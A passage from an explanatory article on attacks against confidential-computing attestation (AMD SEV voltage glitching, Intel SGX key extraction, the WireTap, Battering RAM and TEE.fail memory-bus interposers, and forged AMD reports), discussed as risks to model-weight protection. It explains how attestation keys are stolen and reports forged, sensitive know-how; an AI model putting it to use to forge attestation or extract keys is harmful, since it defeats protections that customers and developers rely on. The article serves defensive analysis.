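They also considered ways to stop the glitch. A circuit that detects abnormal voltages, like those often found in smart cards, could shut the processor down. Boot code could repeat its important checks, so that one fault isn't enough. They thought moving the voltage regulator inside the processor package would not fully solve the problem, because researchers can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses from outside. All of these are changes to future chips, and Buhren and Jacob's slides list the mitigations for chips already in data centres as "none".

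The seed in those chips has remained a target. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted it from a Zen 3 server processor without any hardware tools.

### A stolen key works against machines elsewhere

The 2021 paper describes two ways to use the glitch, and they ask very different things of the attacker.

In one attack, the attacker glitches the server that runs the victim's virtual machine and installs modified firmware there. AMD's firmware has a debugging command that decrypts a virtual machine's memory, but the command runs only if the owner allowed debugging at launch. The modified firmware removes that restriction. The team carried this out on a Zen 2 system running the latest SEV firmware. Attestation still succeeds because the virtual machine's measurement covers the customer's software, not AMD's firmware. The attacker needs access to that particular server,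 though the microcontroller is small enough to fit inside an ordinary server case.

In the other, the attacker never touches the victim's server. They buy any processor of a suitable type, extract its key, and use the key to pose as a genuine protected machine. The 2019 paper gave an example using migration, the routine practice of moving a running virtual machine from one server to another. Under the original SEV, the old server's secure processor checks the new server's certificates and then encrypts the virtual machine's memory for the new server. An administrator who can order a migration can present certificates signed with a stolen CEK. The secure processor finds that they lead back to AMD and encrypts the memory with keys that the administrator can unwrap. This works even if the old server has no flaws. The stolen key can come from any processor of the same generation, but if the provider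 uses its own certificate authority, the administrator also needs that authority's signature.

In SEV-SNP, a migration agent approves migrations. The agent is a separate protected virtual machine that holds the keys for moving its clients. The attacker forges an attestation report so that the customer accepts a malicious agent, which then decrypts the customer's memory.

A developer who serves a model could forbid migration, since a new server can load the encrypted weights afresh. That would close this route but wouldn't protect the first release of the weight key, which depends on the same signatures.

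### AMD's reply and the malicious insider

AMD acknowledged the team's findings but gave no official statement for the paper. To the press, it played down the danger. According to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, AMD said the attack had little practical importance because it required physical access to a server. In *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers*, Carnevale reported that AMD replied that this was not a remote attack.

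Buhren answered that the attacker needs physical access to an Epyc processor, but not necessarily the one running the victim's virtual machine. "A malicious admin could buy the CPU somewhere", he told TechRadar, and then use its keys in the data centre. He thought this made the attack much more dangerous, because nobody would have to tamper with a machine there.

AMD's reply is correct about the extraction but does not address what the extracted key can do. SecurityWeek's *Voltage Glitching Attack on AMD Chips Poses Risk to Cloud Environments* judged that the four hours of preparation significantly lowered the real-world risk. That is a fair point about an intruder in a server room, but it doesn't apply to a host that owns its servers or to anyone working on their own chip.

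AMD's promises were less clear than either side made them sound. The 2021 paper quotes a 2016 document in which AMD claimed that even a malicious data-centre administrator could not access the data in a protected virtual machine. AMD's 2020 white paper described the hypervisor in the original SEV as "benign but vulnerable", meaning badly defended but not hostile, and reserved protection against a hostile one for SEV-SNP. The white paper also excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine, because they are very complex and require extensive local access and resources. It doesn't mention voltage glitching, and an attack using a $42 kit hardly fits that description.

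AMD made the exclusion explicit two years later, after Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, used voltage glitching on AMD's consumer processors to extract the secrets of the built-in security module that can hold a computer's disk-encryption keys. AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* (2023) states that physical attacks are outside the threat model for the affected desktop and laptop chips, and that the method works only on individual units and with prolonged physical access. This is a reasonable defence for a laptop, since the secrets in its security module mostly protect that laptop, but a server processor is different because distant strangers rely on its secret.

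Unlike Intel's anonymous keys, AMD's chip-specific keys let a developer tie an attestation report to a particular chip. The Berlin group found that a chip's identifier comes from the same fused secret as its CEK, so it stays the same through every firmware update. A broker needs the identifier to fetch the right certificate, and a report signed with a stolen VCEK passes only against the certificate of the chip the key came from. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes an exception, a key that AMD certifies for a whole cloud provider. A developer who releases weight keys only to enrolled chips, and accepts only chip-specific keys, can therefore reject a processor that somebody bought and took apart at home. The host would have to glitch an enrolled server instead, which it could do to a Zen 3 machine in a working day, based on the Berlin team's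 figures.

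## 2020 to 2022: Stolen Intel keys used against running services

In 2022 a group took secrets from two services that relied on Intel's SGX. In the attacks described so far, researchers had extracted platform keys but had not used them to take secrets from a working service. The group forged attestation reports to get disc-decryption keys from the maker of a Blu-ray player. They also obtained a blockchain's master secret without forging anything, because the network had given it to a genuine computer with a known flaw. Intel had a process for shutting out vulnerable machines, but it was slow, and a service could ignore the result.

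### SGAxe: a fully updated machine

Two years after Foreshadow, the SGAxe attack again extracted one of Intel's anonymous EPID attestation keys, this time from a machine with every available update. SGAxe built on an earlier attack, CacheOut. Other attacks had read leftover data from small processor buffers, so Intel had advised operating systems to clear them. CacheOut pushed the victim's data out of the L1 cache and into a buffer after the clearing. As in Foreshadow, this exposed the seal key, which the researchers used to obtain the attestation key. According to *CacheOut*, Intel rated the machine trusted, and its verification service accepted quotes that the researchers had signed themselves.

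The team then opened a Twitter account that would sign any message sent to it. Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues reported in their conference talk *CacheOut and SGAxe* that it signed more than 100 quotes within two hours. To prevent abuse, they set the field that identifies an enclave's author to a fixed value. Intel's service still trusted the key a month after the paper came out. According to the talk, Intel couldn't quickly reject the old version because SGX users first had to install an update to the BIOS, the computer's start-up firmware.

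The talk also described how an attacker might use a stolen key against the messaging service Signal. Signal stores users' contacts encrypted under a key derived from the user's PIN and a random seed. It keeps copies of the seed in several enclaves, which limit how often anyone can guess the PIN, since it may have only four digits. Someone with access to the network between the enclaves could use a forged quote to join as another replica and request the whole log, including the seeds. The team did not try this, and said the attack would take a subpoena, an insider or hacked machines. A host that serves someone else's model already has access to the network between its servers, so servers that pass a weight key to one another would have the same weakness.

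### ÆPIC Leak: reading old data directly

In *ÆPIC Leak*, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022) found a flaw that returned secret data directly, whereas Foreshadow and SGAxe had to infer it from tiny differences in timing. Software can read the settings of each processor core's interrupt controller through a range of memory addresses, some of which have no defined contents. On Intel's Ice Lake and Alder Lake chips, reading those undefined addresses returned leftover data that had recently passed between two of the processor's caches, including unencrypted data from enclaves.

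Only privileged software could read the addresses, and hypervisors normally keep them from customers' virtual machines. A cloud customer therefore couldn't use the flaw against a neighbour, but the machine's operator could. Borrello and colleagues used it to extract the quoting enclave's seal key and, as in Foreshadow, used that to get the machine's EPID private key. They wrote that the keys from a single up-to-date machine were enough to break SGX attestation everywhere. Intel had already announced that it was dropping SGX from the affected laptop and desktop chips, but it kept SGX on servers. The researchers warned that the attack might also affect virtual machines protected by TDX, which bases its attestation on SGX.

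They reported the flaw to Intel on 8 December 2021, and it became public on 9 August 2022. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a study better known as SGX.Fail, reports that Intel still rated the affected machines as trusted two months later.

### How Intel shuts out a stolen key

Intel calls its repair process TCB recovery. The TCB, or trusted computing base, is all the hardware, firmware and software that the protection depends on. Intel writes new microcode with a higher security version, computer makers include it in a BIOS update, and the owner installs the update.

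The updated machine then gets a new key for its new version, as it did after Foreshadow. In the certificate-based system that replaced EPID, Intel also issues a new certificate for that key. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* states that the chip's identifier, the PPID, does not depend on the version. An enrolled chip would therefore keep its identity through every update, which was not possible with EPID's pseudonyms.

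Verifiers must also stop accepting the old version. Intel publishes signed data showing which versions are current, and a verifier that applies the new data will identify a report signed with an old key as out of date. Until verifiers switch to the new data, a thief can keep using an old key even if every honest machine has changed its own. Intel can also revoke a single machine's certificate if it knows which key the thief has.

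For ÆPIC Leak, Intel planned the switch for 7 March 2023, seven months after the flaw became public. After the SGX.Fail researchers reported their findings to Intel, the company moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some platforms and January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

### Why verifiers accepted outdated machines

SGX.Fail catalogues the published attacks on SGX, recording what each could leak, which processors it affected, and whether Intel or the enclave's developer had to fix it. It also compares the dates on which six major vulnerabilities became public with the dates on which computer makers released BIOS updates for them. The makers typically took almost two months, though some products had a fix before the flaw was public and others waited several months or never got one. These figures don't include the time owners took to install the updates.

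Intel gave unpatched machines a grace period after a flaw became public, because rejecting them immediately would have cut off many honest users who had no update to install. Intel explains that EPID made the problem harder, because the machines were anonymous and the company running the service often didn't control them. Some software vendors wanted a longer grace period and others wanted none, but every quote went to the same Intel service, which applied a single policy.

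The newer system lets each verifier choose, but Intel's default has become much more lenient. In 2023 Intel described a delay of six to eight weeks between disclosing a flaw and releasing new verification data. The delay is now 12 months unless the verifier requests the "early" data, as an Intel moderator explained in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives the dates for a set of TDX flaws made public on 10 February 2026. A key broker requesting the early data could require the fixes from that day, but one using the default won't require them until 10 February 2027.

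For a time, even a careful broker could end up using old verification data, because Intel had several validly signed versions in circulation and a verifier that checked only the signature couldn't tell them apart. In *Act now*, Beekman (2025) argued that this had mattered little when the versions were at most six weeks apart, but that with a 12-month gap a host could put off security updates for a year without the customer noticing. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation products, but Intel's announcement confirms the 12-month gap. Intel now publishes a signed list of version numbers that a broker can use to check that its data is recent enough.

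A broker that accepted only "UpToDate" would reject machines affected by ÆPIC Leak even after their owners had installed the fix. Intel lists the response for that flaw as "SWHardeningNeeded", meaning that the enclave's own software also needs protections, with a further warning if hyperthreading is on. Intel's data doesn't show whether the enclave has those protections. A model developer knows whether its own loader does, because it wrote the loader and knows its measurement, but someone relying on another company's enclave has to trust that company.

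Most of the reasons for leniency are weak when the secret is a model. A developer that deals with a few hosts can require prompt updates by contract and withhold the weight key until a server has the fix. Some servers would then sit idle until the computer maker shipped an update. Intel's guidance now lists some fixes that operators can load without a new BIOS, but others still require one.

### PowerDVD: a forged report for a decryption key

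CyberLink's PowerDVD plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, which use a copy-protection scheme called AACS2. PowerDVD kept the AACS2 decryption keys in an SGX enclave so that the computer's owner couldn't copy them. CyberLink's server sent the keys to the enclave after attestation, much as a key broker would send a weight key.

SGX.Fail reports that PowerDVD ran on a laptop processor still vulnerable to Foreshadow, which had been public for four years. The researchers used Foreshadow to extract the machine's attestation keys, then ran CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX, where they could watch everything it did. When the code contacted CyberLink's server, they signed the attestation report with the extracted keys. The server could not distinguish it from a real enclave and sent the AACS2 keys. Anyone with those keys could play the discs they protect without SGX.

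The researchers did not need a new flaw in Intel's chips. Intel's recovery had partly worked, since its service labelled unpatched machines "GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE", but CyberLink accepted them anyway. *CacheOut* reported in 2020 that Intel had long since revoked the keys extracted with Foreshadow, yet an unpatched machine still had a key that CyberLink would accept. The researchers expected CyberLink to keep accepting such machines, since it could hardly ask people to keep updating their BIOS to watch films.

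It was a commercial choice, perhaps a sensible one for films. If a developer made the same exception for one old server, anyone with an old chip of that type could request the weights.

### Secret Network: one node was enough

Secret Network is a blockchain that runs its programs inside enclaves to keep users' transactions private. Users encrypt their messages with one public key for the whole network, and every node (participating computer) can decrypt them inside its enclave. The private key comes from a master secret that all nodes share, called the consensus seed. A new node that passed attestation received the seed and stored an encrypted copy on its disk.

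The researchers bought a computer with the ÆPIC flaw and registered it by following the network's ordinary instructions. When the enclave decrypted its stored copy of the seed, they used the flaw to read it. Their machine was a real SGX computer running the approved code, so its attestation report was accurate. It passed attestation because Intel had not yet started rejecting that version of the microcode. The researchers first worked as two independent teams, and both succeeded. To prove they had succeeded without exposing anyone, they signed a message with a key derived from the main network's seed and then destroyed their copies of the key material.

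Anyone with the seed could decrypt all private transactions on that chain since it began, but could not alter the ledger, so users' funds were generally safe. Secret Network had warned in its documentation that users would lose their privacy if SGX were broken, but had also described such attacks as theoretical or needing a laboratory. The affected PCs were cheap and widely available.

The only urgent step for an attacker was registering a vulnerable machine, which took no expertise. Extracting the seed was difficult, but it happened on the attacker's own computer, so anyone who registered between 9 August and 4 October 2022 could do it years later.

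On 4 October the developers withdrew their access key to Intel's attestation service, which stopped all new registrations. Secret Network (2022) says it had learned of the problem the day before. On 2 November it upgraded the network, ejected the vulnerable nodes and deleted their secrets. The upgrade could not delete secrets from any disk copies that operators had already made.

Secret Network was confident that no data had leaked. It counted only about 20 vulnerable machines that had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own, and linked nearly all the others to known participants. The researchers replied that the count relied on registrations recorded on the blockchain, and that an attacker could have used an existing node to pass the seed to a vulnerable machine without recording anything there. Secret Network called this theoretically possible but not plausible.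 Nothing suggests that anyone did it, but the researchers are right that the registrations can't rule it out.

### A secret shared by many machines

The developers estimated that about 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. Any one of these could reveal the seed, even if all the other nodes were secure. This design is common among blockchains of this kind. *The Forking Way* (2024) found that the Phala and Ten networks also relied on one secret shared by all their enclaves.

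Suppose that each of n servers holds the same secret, and that each has a chance p of compromise, independently of the others. The chance that the secret leaks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 100 servers has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63%. The risk is higher in a network that anyone can join, because an attacker can add a server known to be weak instead of waiting for a random one to fail. Giving every server a different weight key would not reduce the risk to a model, since each key still unlocks the same weights.

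After the attack, Secret Network limited new nodes to server-class hardware. This excluded the cheap PCs but still admitted any chip of an approved type. Secret Network did not list the individual nodes it trusted until after another attack in 2025.

It also began work in 2022 on a way to change the seed, so that a thief with the old one could read only past data. This helps a network that handles new transactions every day, but a model's weights stay the same after release. A thief who has decrypted them still has them after the developer re-encrypts the files or Intel revokes the chip's certificate. The new key would protect only later versions of the model.

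A developer can have the loader keep the weight key only in protected memory and ask the broker for it again at each start. The host could still read the key while the loader was running, but it would have no sealed copy on disk to hold onto until someone found a flaw that opened it.

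## 2025: Low-cost memory-bus devices extract current Intel keys

In September and October 2025, academic researchers extracted signing keys from Intel servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. They used an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module, to watch the encrypted data passing between the two. Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak had depended on processor bugs, which Intel repaired with microcode. The interposer attacks instead exploited the way server chips are designed to encrypt memory, which Intel cannot change in chips it has already sold.

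### The certificate chain on Intel's servers

In the system that replaced EPID, each Intel server has its own platform key, called the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and Intel issues a certificate for it. The processor derives the private half from its built-in secrets and its security version, and gives it only to Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), a small program.

The PCE doesn't sign reports about customers' software. It certifies the key of the quoting enclave, which does:

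1. The quoting enclave generates its own key pair, the quoting key.
2. It requests a local report on itself from the processor and includes a hash of the public quoting key.
3. The PCE checks the local report, which must come from the same machine, and signs it with the PCK.
4. The quoting enclave then signs customers' reports with the quoting key, and attaches the PCE's signature and Intel's certificate.

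A key broker checks the customer's report against the quoting key, the quoting key against the PCK, and the PCK against Intel's root certificate. It also checks that the local report in this chain describes Intel's quoting enclave.

TDX virtual machines use the same chain. The processor produces a local report on the virtual machine, and a quoting enclave signs it. TDX is newer than SGX and doesn't put customers' software in enclaves, but the credibility of its reports still depends on two SGX enclaves, the quoting enclave and the PCE. Chuang and colleagues call the PCE the single source of trust for both technologies.

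Someone who steals a PCK can forge a quote without using an enclave. They generate a quoting key on any computer, write a local report that attributes the key to Intel's quoting enclave, and sign that report with the PCK. The broker then finds a valid chain to Intel. Unlike a stolen EPID key, a stolen PCK identifies the chip it came from.

The PCE is an ordinary enclave running on the main processor cores. Its working data passes through the server's memory modules, where only encryption protects it.

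### What server chips gave up for more memory

The first SGX processors, made for personal computers, encrypted enclave memory in a way that would have blocked the 2025 attacks. The processor kept a counter for each block of protected memory, increased it at every write, and used it in the encryption, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertexts. The processor also stored a check value for each block and arranged the counters in a tree whose top never left the chip. If someone put an old block back into memory with its old check value and counter, the tree no longer matched and the processor detected the replay.

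Each access to protected memory could therefore require several more to fetch and verify the counters. *SecScale*, a research proposal for protecting large memories, puts the practical limit of early SGX at about 256 MB, beyond which the hardware overheads outweighed the benefits. Chuang and colleagues say Intel's change of design increased encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Either old limit would have been far too small for whole virtual machines. Sakurai writes that Intel discontinued SGX on consumer chips partly for performance reasons.

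For servers, Intel dropped the counters and adopted a standard method called AES-XTS, which encrypts data in pieces of 16 bytes. For a piece of data P at a given physical address, the processor computes

T = E₂(address)

C = E₁(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here E₁ and E₂ are encryption with two secret keys, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and C is the ciphertext that goes to the memory module. The tweak T makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always gives the same C. AMD's memory encryption has the same property.

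Intel offers an optional mode for some server chips that restores part of the lost protection. The processor calculates a 28-bit check value for each 64 bytes of memory and stores it in the space that memory modules reserve for error correction. This adds no memory traffic but leaves less room for correcting errors. The check covers the ciphertext and the tweak, so the processor detects when someone alters data or moves it to another address. It includes no counter, so it does not stop replay, and it does not hide repeated ciphertexts. The mode may obstruct a device that alters memory traffic, but it does not stop one that only reads it.

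### From repeated ciphertexts to a private key

Matching ciphertexts works best on values with few possibilities. A private key is a random number of about 256 bits, so it has too many possible ciphertexts to list. The researchers instead watched the processor use the key.

Intel's enclaves sign with ECDSA, a common signature scheme. To sign a message with hash h using the private key d, the software picks a new secret number k. From k it computes a public number r, and then

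s = (h + r·d) / k

in arithmetic modulo a fixed large prime. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for just one signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r

Everything on the right except k is public, so k needs as much protection as d.

Computing r means multiplying a point on an elliptic curve by k. Software does this in steps, each using a few bits of k to choose an entry from a short precomputed table. If each step uses 4 bits, for example, the table has only 16 entries. An observer who can tell from the ciphertexts which entry the software used learns those 4 bits, and repeating this for every step gives all of k. Chuang and colleagues report in a poster that a single signing operation was enough to extract an Intel attestation key.

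Cryptographers already write "constant-time" signing code, which takes the same time and touches the same memory addresses whatever the secret is, so a cache attack like CacheQuote reveals nothing about the secret. But the table entry the code selects still depends on the secret, and if the code writes that entry to main memory, the interposer can record its ciphertext.

The attacker also needs control of the operating system to make the processor send the relevant data to memory instead of keeping it in its caches, and to pause the enclave at useful moments. A host has this control over its own servers.

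### WireTap and the $170,000 estimate

Researchers had put a device on an SGX machine's memory bus before. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) describes Membuster, an attack that observes memory addresses, which the processor sends to the memory modules unencrypted. The team could infer something about what an enclave was doing from the pattern of addresses, but they did not read data by matching ciphertexts.

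Chuang and colleagues cite that work for an estimate that a setup for observing the memory bus costs around $170,000, and they call such figures vastly overestimated. High cost estimates had supported a common argument for ignoring physical attacks. Companies that relied on TEEs often acknowledged past breaks but maintained that attackers would need a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment.

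A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University made WireTap public on 30 September 2025. It cost less than $1,000 and worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use older DDR4 memory. The team used the interposer to slow and record memory traffic, and according to SecurityWeek they extracted the machine's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. With that key they could forge reports that passed Intel's own verification software.

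WireTap does not require the attacker to write to memory, so the optional integrity check would not have stopped it. In its TEE.fail notice, Intel describes WireTap's interposer as a passive device that reads ciphertext and builds a dictionary from it.

### Battering RAM: replaying memory for 50 euros

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium published a different attack on DDR4 servers the same day. Their interposer changes memory traffic. KU Leuven says the device costs under 50 euros and the attacker needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

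The device interferes with the address lines so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can then use one address, which the processor treats as unprotected, to copy or replace ciphertext that a TEE stored at the other. In 2024, the same group's BadRAM attack created such aliases with a memory module that misreported its size. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for aliases at startup. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during that check and creates the aliases afterwards.

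An Intel server encrypts the memory of all its SGX enclaves with a single key. An attacker can copy the ciphertext of a victim's enclave, wait until the processor assigns the same address to an enclave the attacker wrote, and put the old ciphertext back. The processor then decrypts the victim's data for the attacker's enclave. The researchers used this to read enclave memory in plaintext without matching ciphertexts. Early SGX would have detected the replay.

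On AMD's servers, Battering RAM attacked the measurement. The secure processor keeps its running hash of a new virtual machine encrypted in main memory. By replaying an older copy of that hash, an attacker can load an altered virtual machine and have the chip issue a genuinely signed report with the approved machine's measurement. BadRAM had done this in 2024, and Battering RAM made it possible again on machines with AMD's fix. The attack does not extract the signing key, so the attacker needs the interposer in the machine that signs the report.

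SecurityWeek reports that the researchers published everything needed to build the device, and confirmed that no software or firmware update can repair the weakness.

### TEE.fail: current servers and TDX

WireTap and Battering RAM left open the possibility that newer servers were safe. Intel's TDX needs these newer machines, whose DDR5 memory runs faster and is harder to observe. TEE.fail (Chuang and colleagues, 28 October 2025) extended WireTap's method to DDR5 and demonstrated it on an Intel fifth-generation Xeon Scalable server and an AMD Zen 5 server. Intel's notice lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and the later Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms concerned.

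The equipment again cost under $1,000. The team bought it second-hand and recorded the traffic with outdated analysers not intended for DDR5. They say a hobbyist could do the same.

Sources disagree on how long the attack takes. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) refers to a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes. Some of the difference may come from whether the time includes opening the server and fitting the device. Chuang and colleagues' finding that one signing operation gives away the key is the better guide, since it means the recording itself can be very short. The difference between three and 15 minutes doesn't matter if the attacker is a host that has the server all year.

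TEE.fail obtained the private half of a PCK from a machine that Intel's verification data rated "UpToDate", the highest status. The researchers believe this was the first complete extraction of an attestation key from a TDX system with that status. They used the PCK to certify their own quoting key, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. As a demonstration, they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification still returned "UpToDate". A broker that compares measurements with an approved list would have rejected that report, but the researchers could just as easily have used approved measurements.

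Intel's usual recovery, a microcode update that gives the server a new PCK, is not enough here because the new PCK passes through the same memory modules under the same kind of encryption. The host can extract it with the same equipment.

### AMD's report key stayed inside the chip

On AMD's server, TEE.fail did not obtain the key that signs attestation reports, because AMD's secure processor signs them inside the processor package and the calculation doesn't appear on the memory bus. Shen and Qin, who work on attacks against AMD's chips, likewise say that TEE.fail extracted a complete PCK on Intel TDX, but on SEV-SNP only brought back attacks that read secrets from ciphertext.

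Those attacks still defeated a recent AMD defence. Earlier researchers had shown that a hypervisor could read a virtual machine's encrypted memory and notice when values repeated. On Zen 5, AMD introduced Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory. The interposer reads the same ciphertext from the memory bus, where the feature has no effect. Chuang and colleagues used the interposer to extract ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine.

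An AMD host with an interposer can therefore steal a secret from a customer's virtual machine, but it can't use that secret to sign reports as the chip. An Intel host can do both, because the two companies put their signing code in different places. Intel's design lets SGX and TDX share one PCE, but it gives the machine's most valuable key no more protection from an interposer than a customer's data.

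TEE.fail doesn't extract AMD's attestation key, but AMD's reports still can't be trusted when the host is hostile. Battering RAM produced a false measurement on AMD without the key, and the Berlin group had already extracted the key by voltage glitching.

### What the researchers did with forged reports

The WireTap team tried its stolen key against four blockchain networks. On Secret Network's test network, the other nodes accepted a forged report, admitted the researchers' machine and sent it the network's consensus seed. Unlike in 2022, no genuine enclave was involved. Secret Network's restriction to server-class chips did not stop the attack, because the stolen key came from a server-class chip.

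SecurityWeek reports a similar result for Phala, another network that runs private programs. The researchers signed reports with their own quoting enclave to obtain the keys that encrypt the programs' data, and could then decrypt that data across the network. On Crust, which pays computers to store files, a machine with a stolen key could submit false proofs that it was storing them.

TEE.fail also examined services built on TDX, including BuilderNet, whose machines assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks. Whoever assembles a block can see trades before they take effect and could profit by placing their own trades first, which is called frontrunning. BuilderNet runs its software inside TDX so that operators can't see the pending trades. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract the service's configuration secrets and frontrun users without being detected. They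 used an instance that was not handling real transactions, but the live service processes millions of dollars a month. Flashbots, the company behind much of BuilderNet, responded that it was working on a way to admit only machines that are provably in approved data centres.

The researchers then attacked dstack, Phala's toolkit for running ordinary software containers in TDX with few changes. They report breaking TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on it. An application's developer could not have prevented this, because even well-written applications depend on the same Intel chain.

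### A GPU report from another computer

One TEE.fail demonstration involved NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Large models run mostly on GPUs, so a service that claims to run a model privately needs to show that both the processor and the GPU are in protected mode. The researchers attacked two applications built on dstack, one that hosts Jupyter notebooks (documents in which people write and run code) and one that is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the researchers ran the workloads with no protection.

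In a relay attack, the researchers presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip.

Software inside the TEE on the main processor normally collects both the processor's report and the GPU's report, tied to the same nonce. The nonce shows that both reports are recent, but not that both chips are in the same machine, since anyone can send a nonce to a GPU elsewhere and get it back in a valid report. The verifier relies on the approved software in the TEE to query the GPU in the same machine. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they no longer had to run that software, and nothing else tied the GPU's report to their computer.

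A stolen Intel key can thus defeat a check on another company's GPU. But a borrowed GPU report is no use to an attacker who can't also forge or subvert the processor's report.

### What the vendors said

When Battering RAM came out in September, Intel and AMD said that physical attacks are outside their products' threat model, and they kept that position for TEE.fail in October. Neither company disputed the findings, and both thanked the TEE.fail researchers for reporting them. Intel did not assign the attacks a CVE number, which the industry uses to track flaws that need fixing.

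AMD's bulletin on TEE.fail refers readers to the 2020 SEV-SNP white paper, which excluded attacks on the memory bus as too complex and demanding. That reason is out of date now that such an attack costs 50 euros, or under $1,000 for the more elaborate version. The exclusion can still define what AMD promises.

In its September response, Intel also suggested Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key (TME-MK), a feature of some Xeon processors, as additional protection. TME-MK encrypts different parts of memory with different keys, which makes it harder to use one TEE to decrypt another's data, but it doesn't prevent repeated ciphertexts. According to Intel's later technical paper, TDX runs on TME-MK with or without the integrity check, so the TDX server that TEE.fail broke a month after Intel's response was already using a form of the feature.

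The vendors leave physical security to the data centre's operator, and at a large cloud provider this is a serious defence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. It calls an interposer attack "loud" because someone would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a live system and recover the data without a colleague noticing or reporting it.

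However, customers often can't confirm that they are getting this protection. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, notes that users generally don't know where the hardware is. Many blockchain networks let anyone join from anywhere. Chuang and colleagues criticise how companies use server TEEs, because many services adopt them to avoid trusting the operator even though the TEEs rely on the operator for physical security.

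### What an update can and cannot change

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update could change the memory encryption engine. The researchers therefore expect interposers to remain useful to attackers for the foreseeable future. Servers last for years, so even a corrected design would leave many vulnerable machines in service.

Neither company has announced a date for such a design. Intel published its technical paper on memory protection in November 2025, shortly after TEE.fail, and revised it in April 2026. In it, Intel explains the limits of the current encryption more openly than in its short advisories, but says only that future implementations "may support additional encryption modes". In September 2026, Sakurai judged that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic. *SecScale* proposes restoring replay protection at server scale by letting the processor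 use data first and verify it slightly later, but it is a research design, not a product.

In the meantime, software can help by mixing fresh random values into sensitive data at every write. Intel warns that doing this only once just makes the attacker's dictionary larger. Intel could in principle rewrite the PCE and its quoting enclaves this way and raise their version numbers, so that brokers could refuse keys from the old versions. That would address the forged reports more directly than new microcode would.

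But it would leave customers' own secrets exposed. Chuang and colleagues stole a node's private key from Secret Network's own enclave, so securing Intel's enclaves is not enough. Every program that handles a secret, and every cryptographic library it uses, would need the same rewriting, and one overlooked calculation could reveal a key. Adding random values in software also doesn't stop Battering RAM on SGX, because the processor itself decrypts the victim's memory for the attacker.

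In the Intel support forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod asked what recovery Intel officially supports after a PCK leaks and how long it takes. Intel can revoke the chip's certificate only if it hears of the leak, and a host that stole the key won't report it. Since the vendors leave defending against physical attacks to their customers, Chuang and colleagues advise customers to verify where a machine is or, more strictly, to give secrets only to listed processors in places known to be secure.

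## 2026: Software attacks forge AMD reports

The interposer attacks of 2025 needed someone to open a server and fit a device to its memory. In 2026, researchers described several ways for a host to make AMD servers produce false reports, using mostly software that the host already controls. AMD could not dismiss these as physical attacks, because it designed SEV-SNP to withstand a hostile hypervisor and hostile start-up firmware. It has released or scheduled fixes for most of them. The most damaging one affects the third-generation Epyc processors, code-named Milan, and AMD decided that it didn't need to act on it.

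### Copied keys and false signing

A host can forge a report by copying a chip's signing key, or the secret from which the key is derived, and signing the report on any computer. The copy keeps working until AMD revokes the chip's certificate, even if the host patches, sells or throws away the server.

The host can also tamper with the data that the chip signs, without extracting the key. The secure processor then puts a wrong measurement in the report and signs it with its genuine key. BadRAM and Battering RAM did this by restoring old memory contents. This attack works only on the chip that the host has tampered with, and the report identifies that chip. Once the machine runs repaired firmware, the host has no extracted key to reuse.

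A broker can defend against false signing by requiring repaired firmware. This also stops a copied key if the host copied only the secret for an older firmware version, but not if it copied the root seed, which gives the keys for every version.

### Extracting Milan's root seed

The Berlin group extracted the seed of a Milan chip in 2021 by voltage glitching. Shen and Qin did it without hardware tools. They assumed an attacker who fully controlled the host's operating system and could rewrite the flash chip that holds the firmware. They rewrote the flash chip through the motherboard's remote-management controller, which a host could do without physical access to the machine.

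Shen and Qin needed two separate protections to fail. One was the check on decrypted firmware. AMD used to ship some of Milan's firmware encrypted. The boot code checked AMD's signature on the encrypted file, then decrypted the file and ran the result without checking that it matched what AMD had written. Someone who could change the decryption key could therefore change what ran without altering the signed file. AMD protected the decryption key with an authentication code, but the secret behind that code is the same in every Milan processor, so anyone who learns it from one chip can produce valid codes for all of them. Shen and Qin used this weakness to run their own program on the secure processor.

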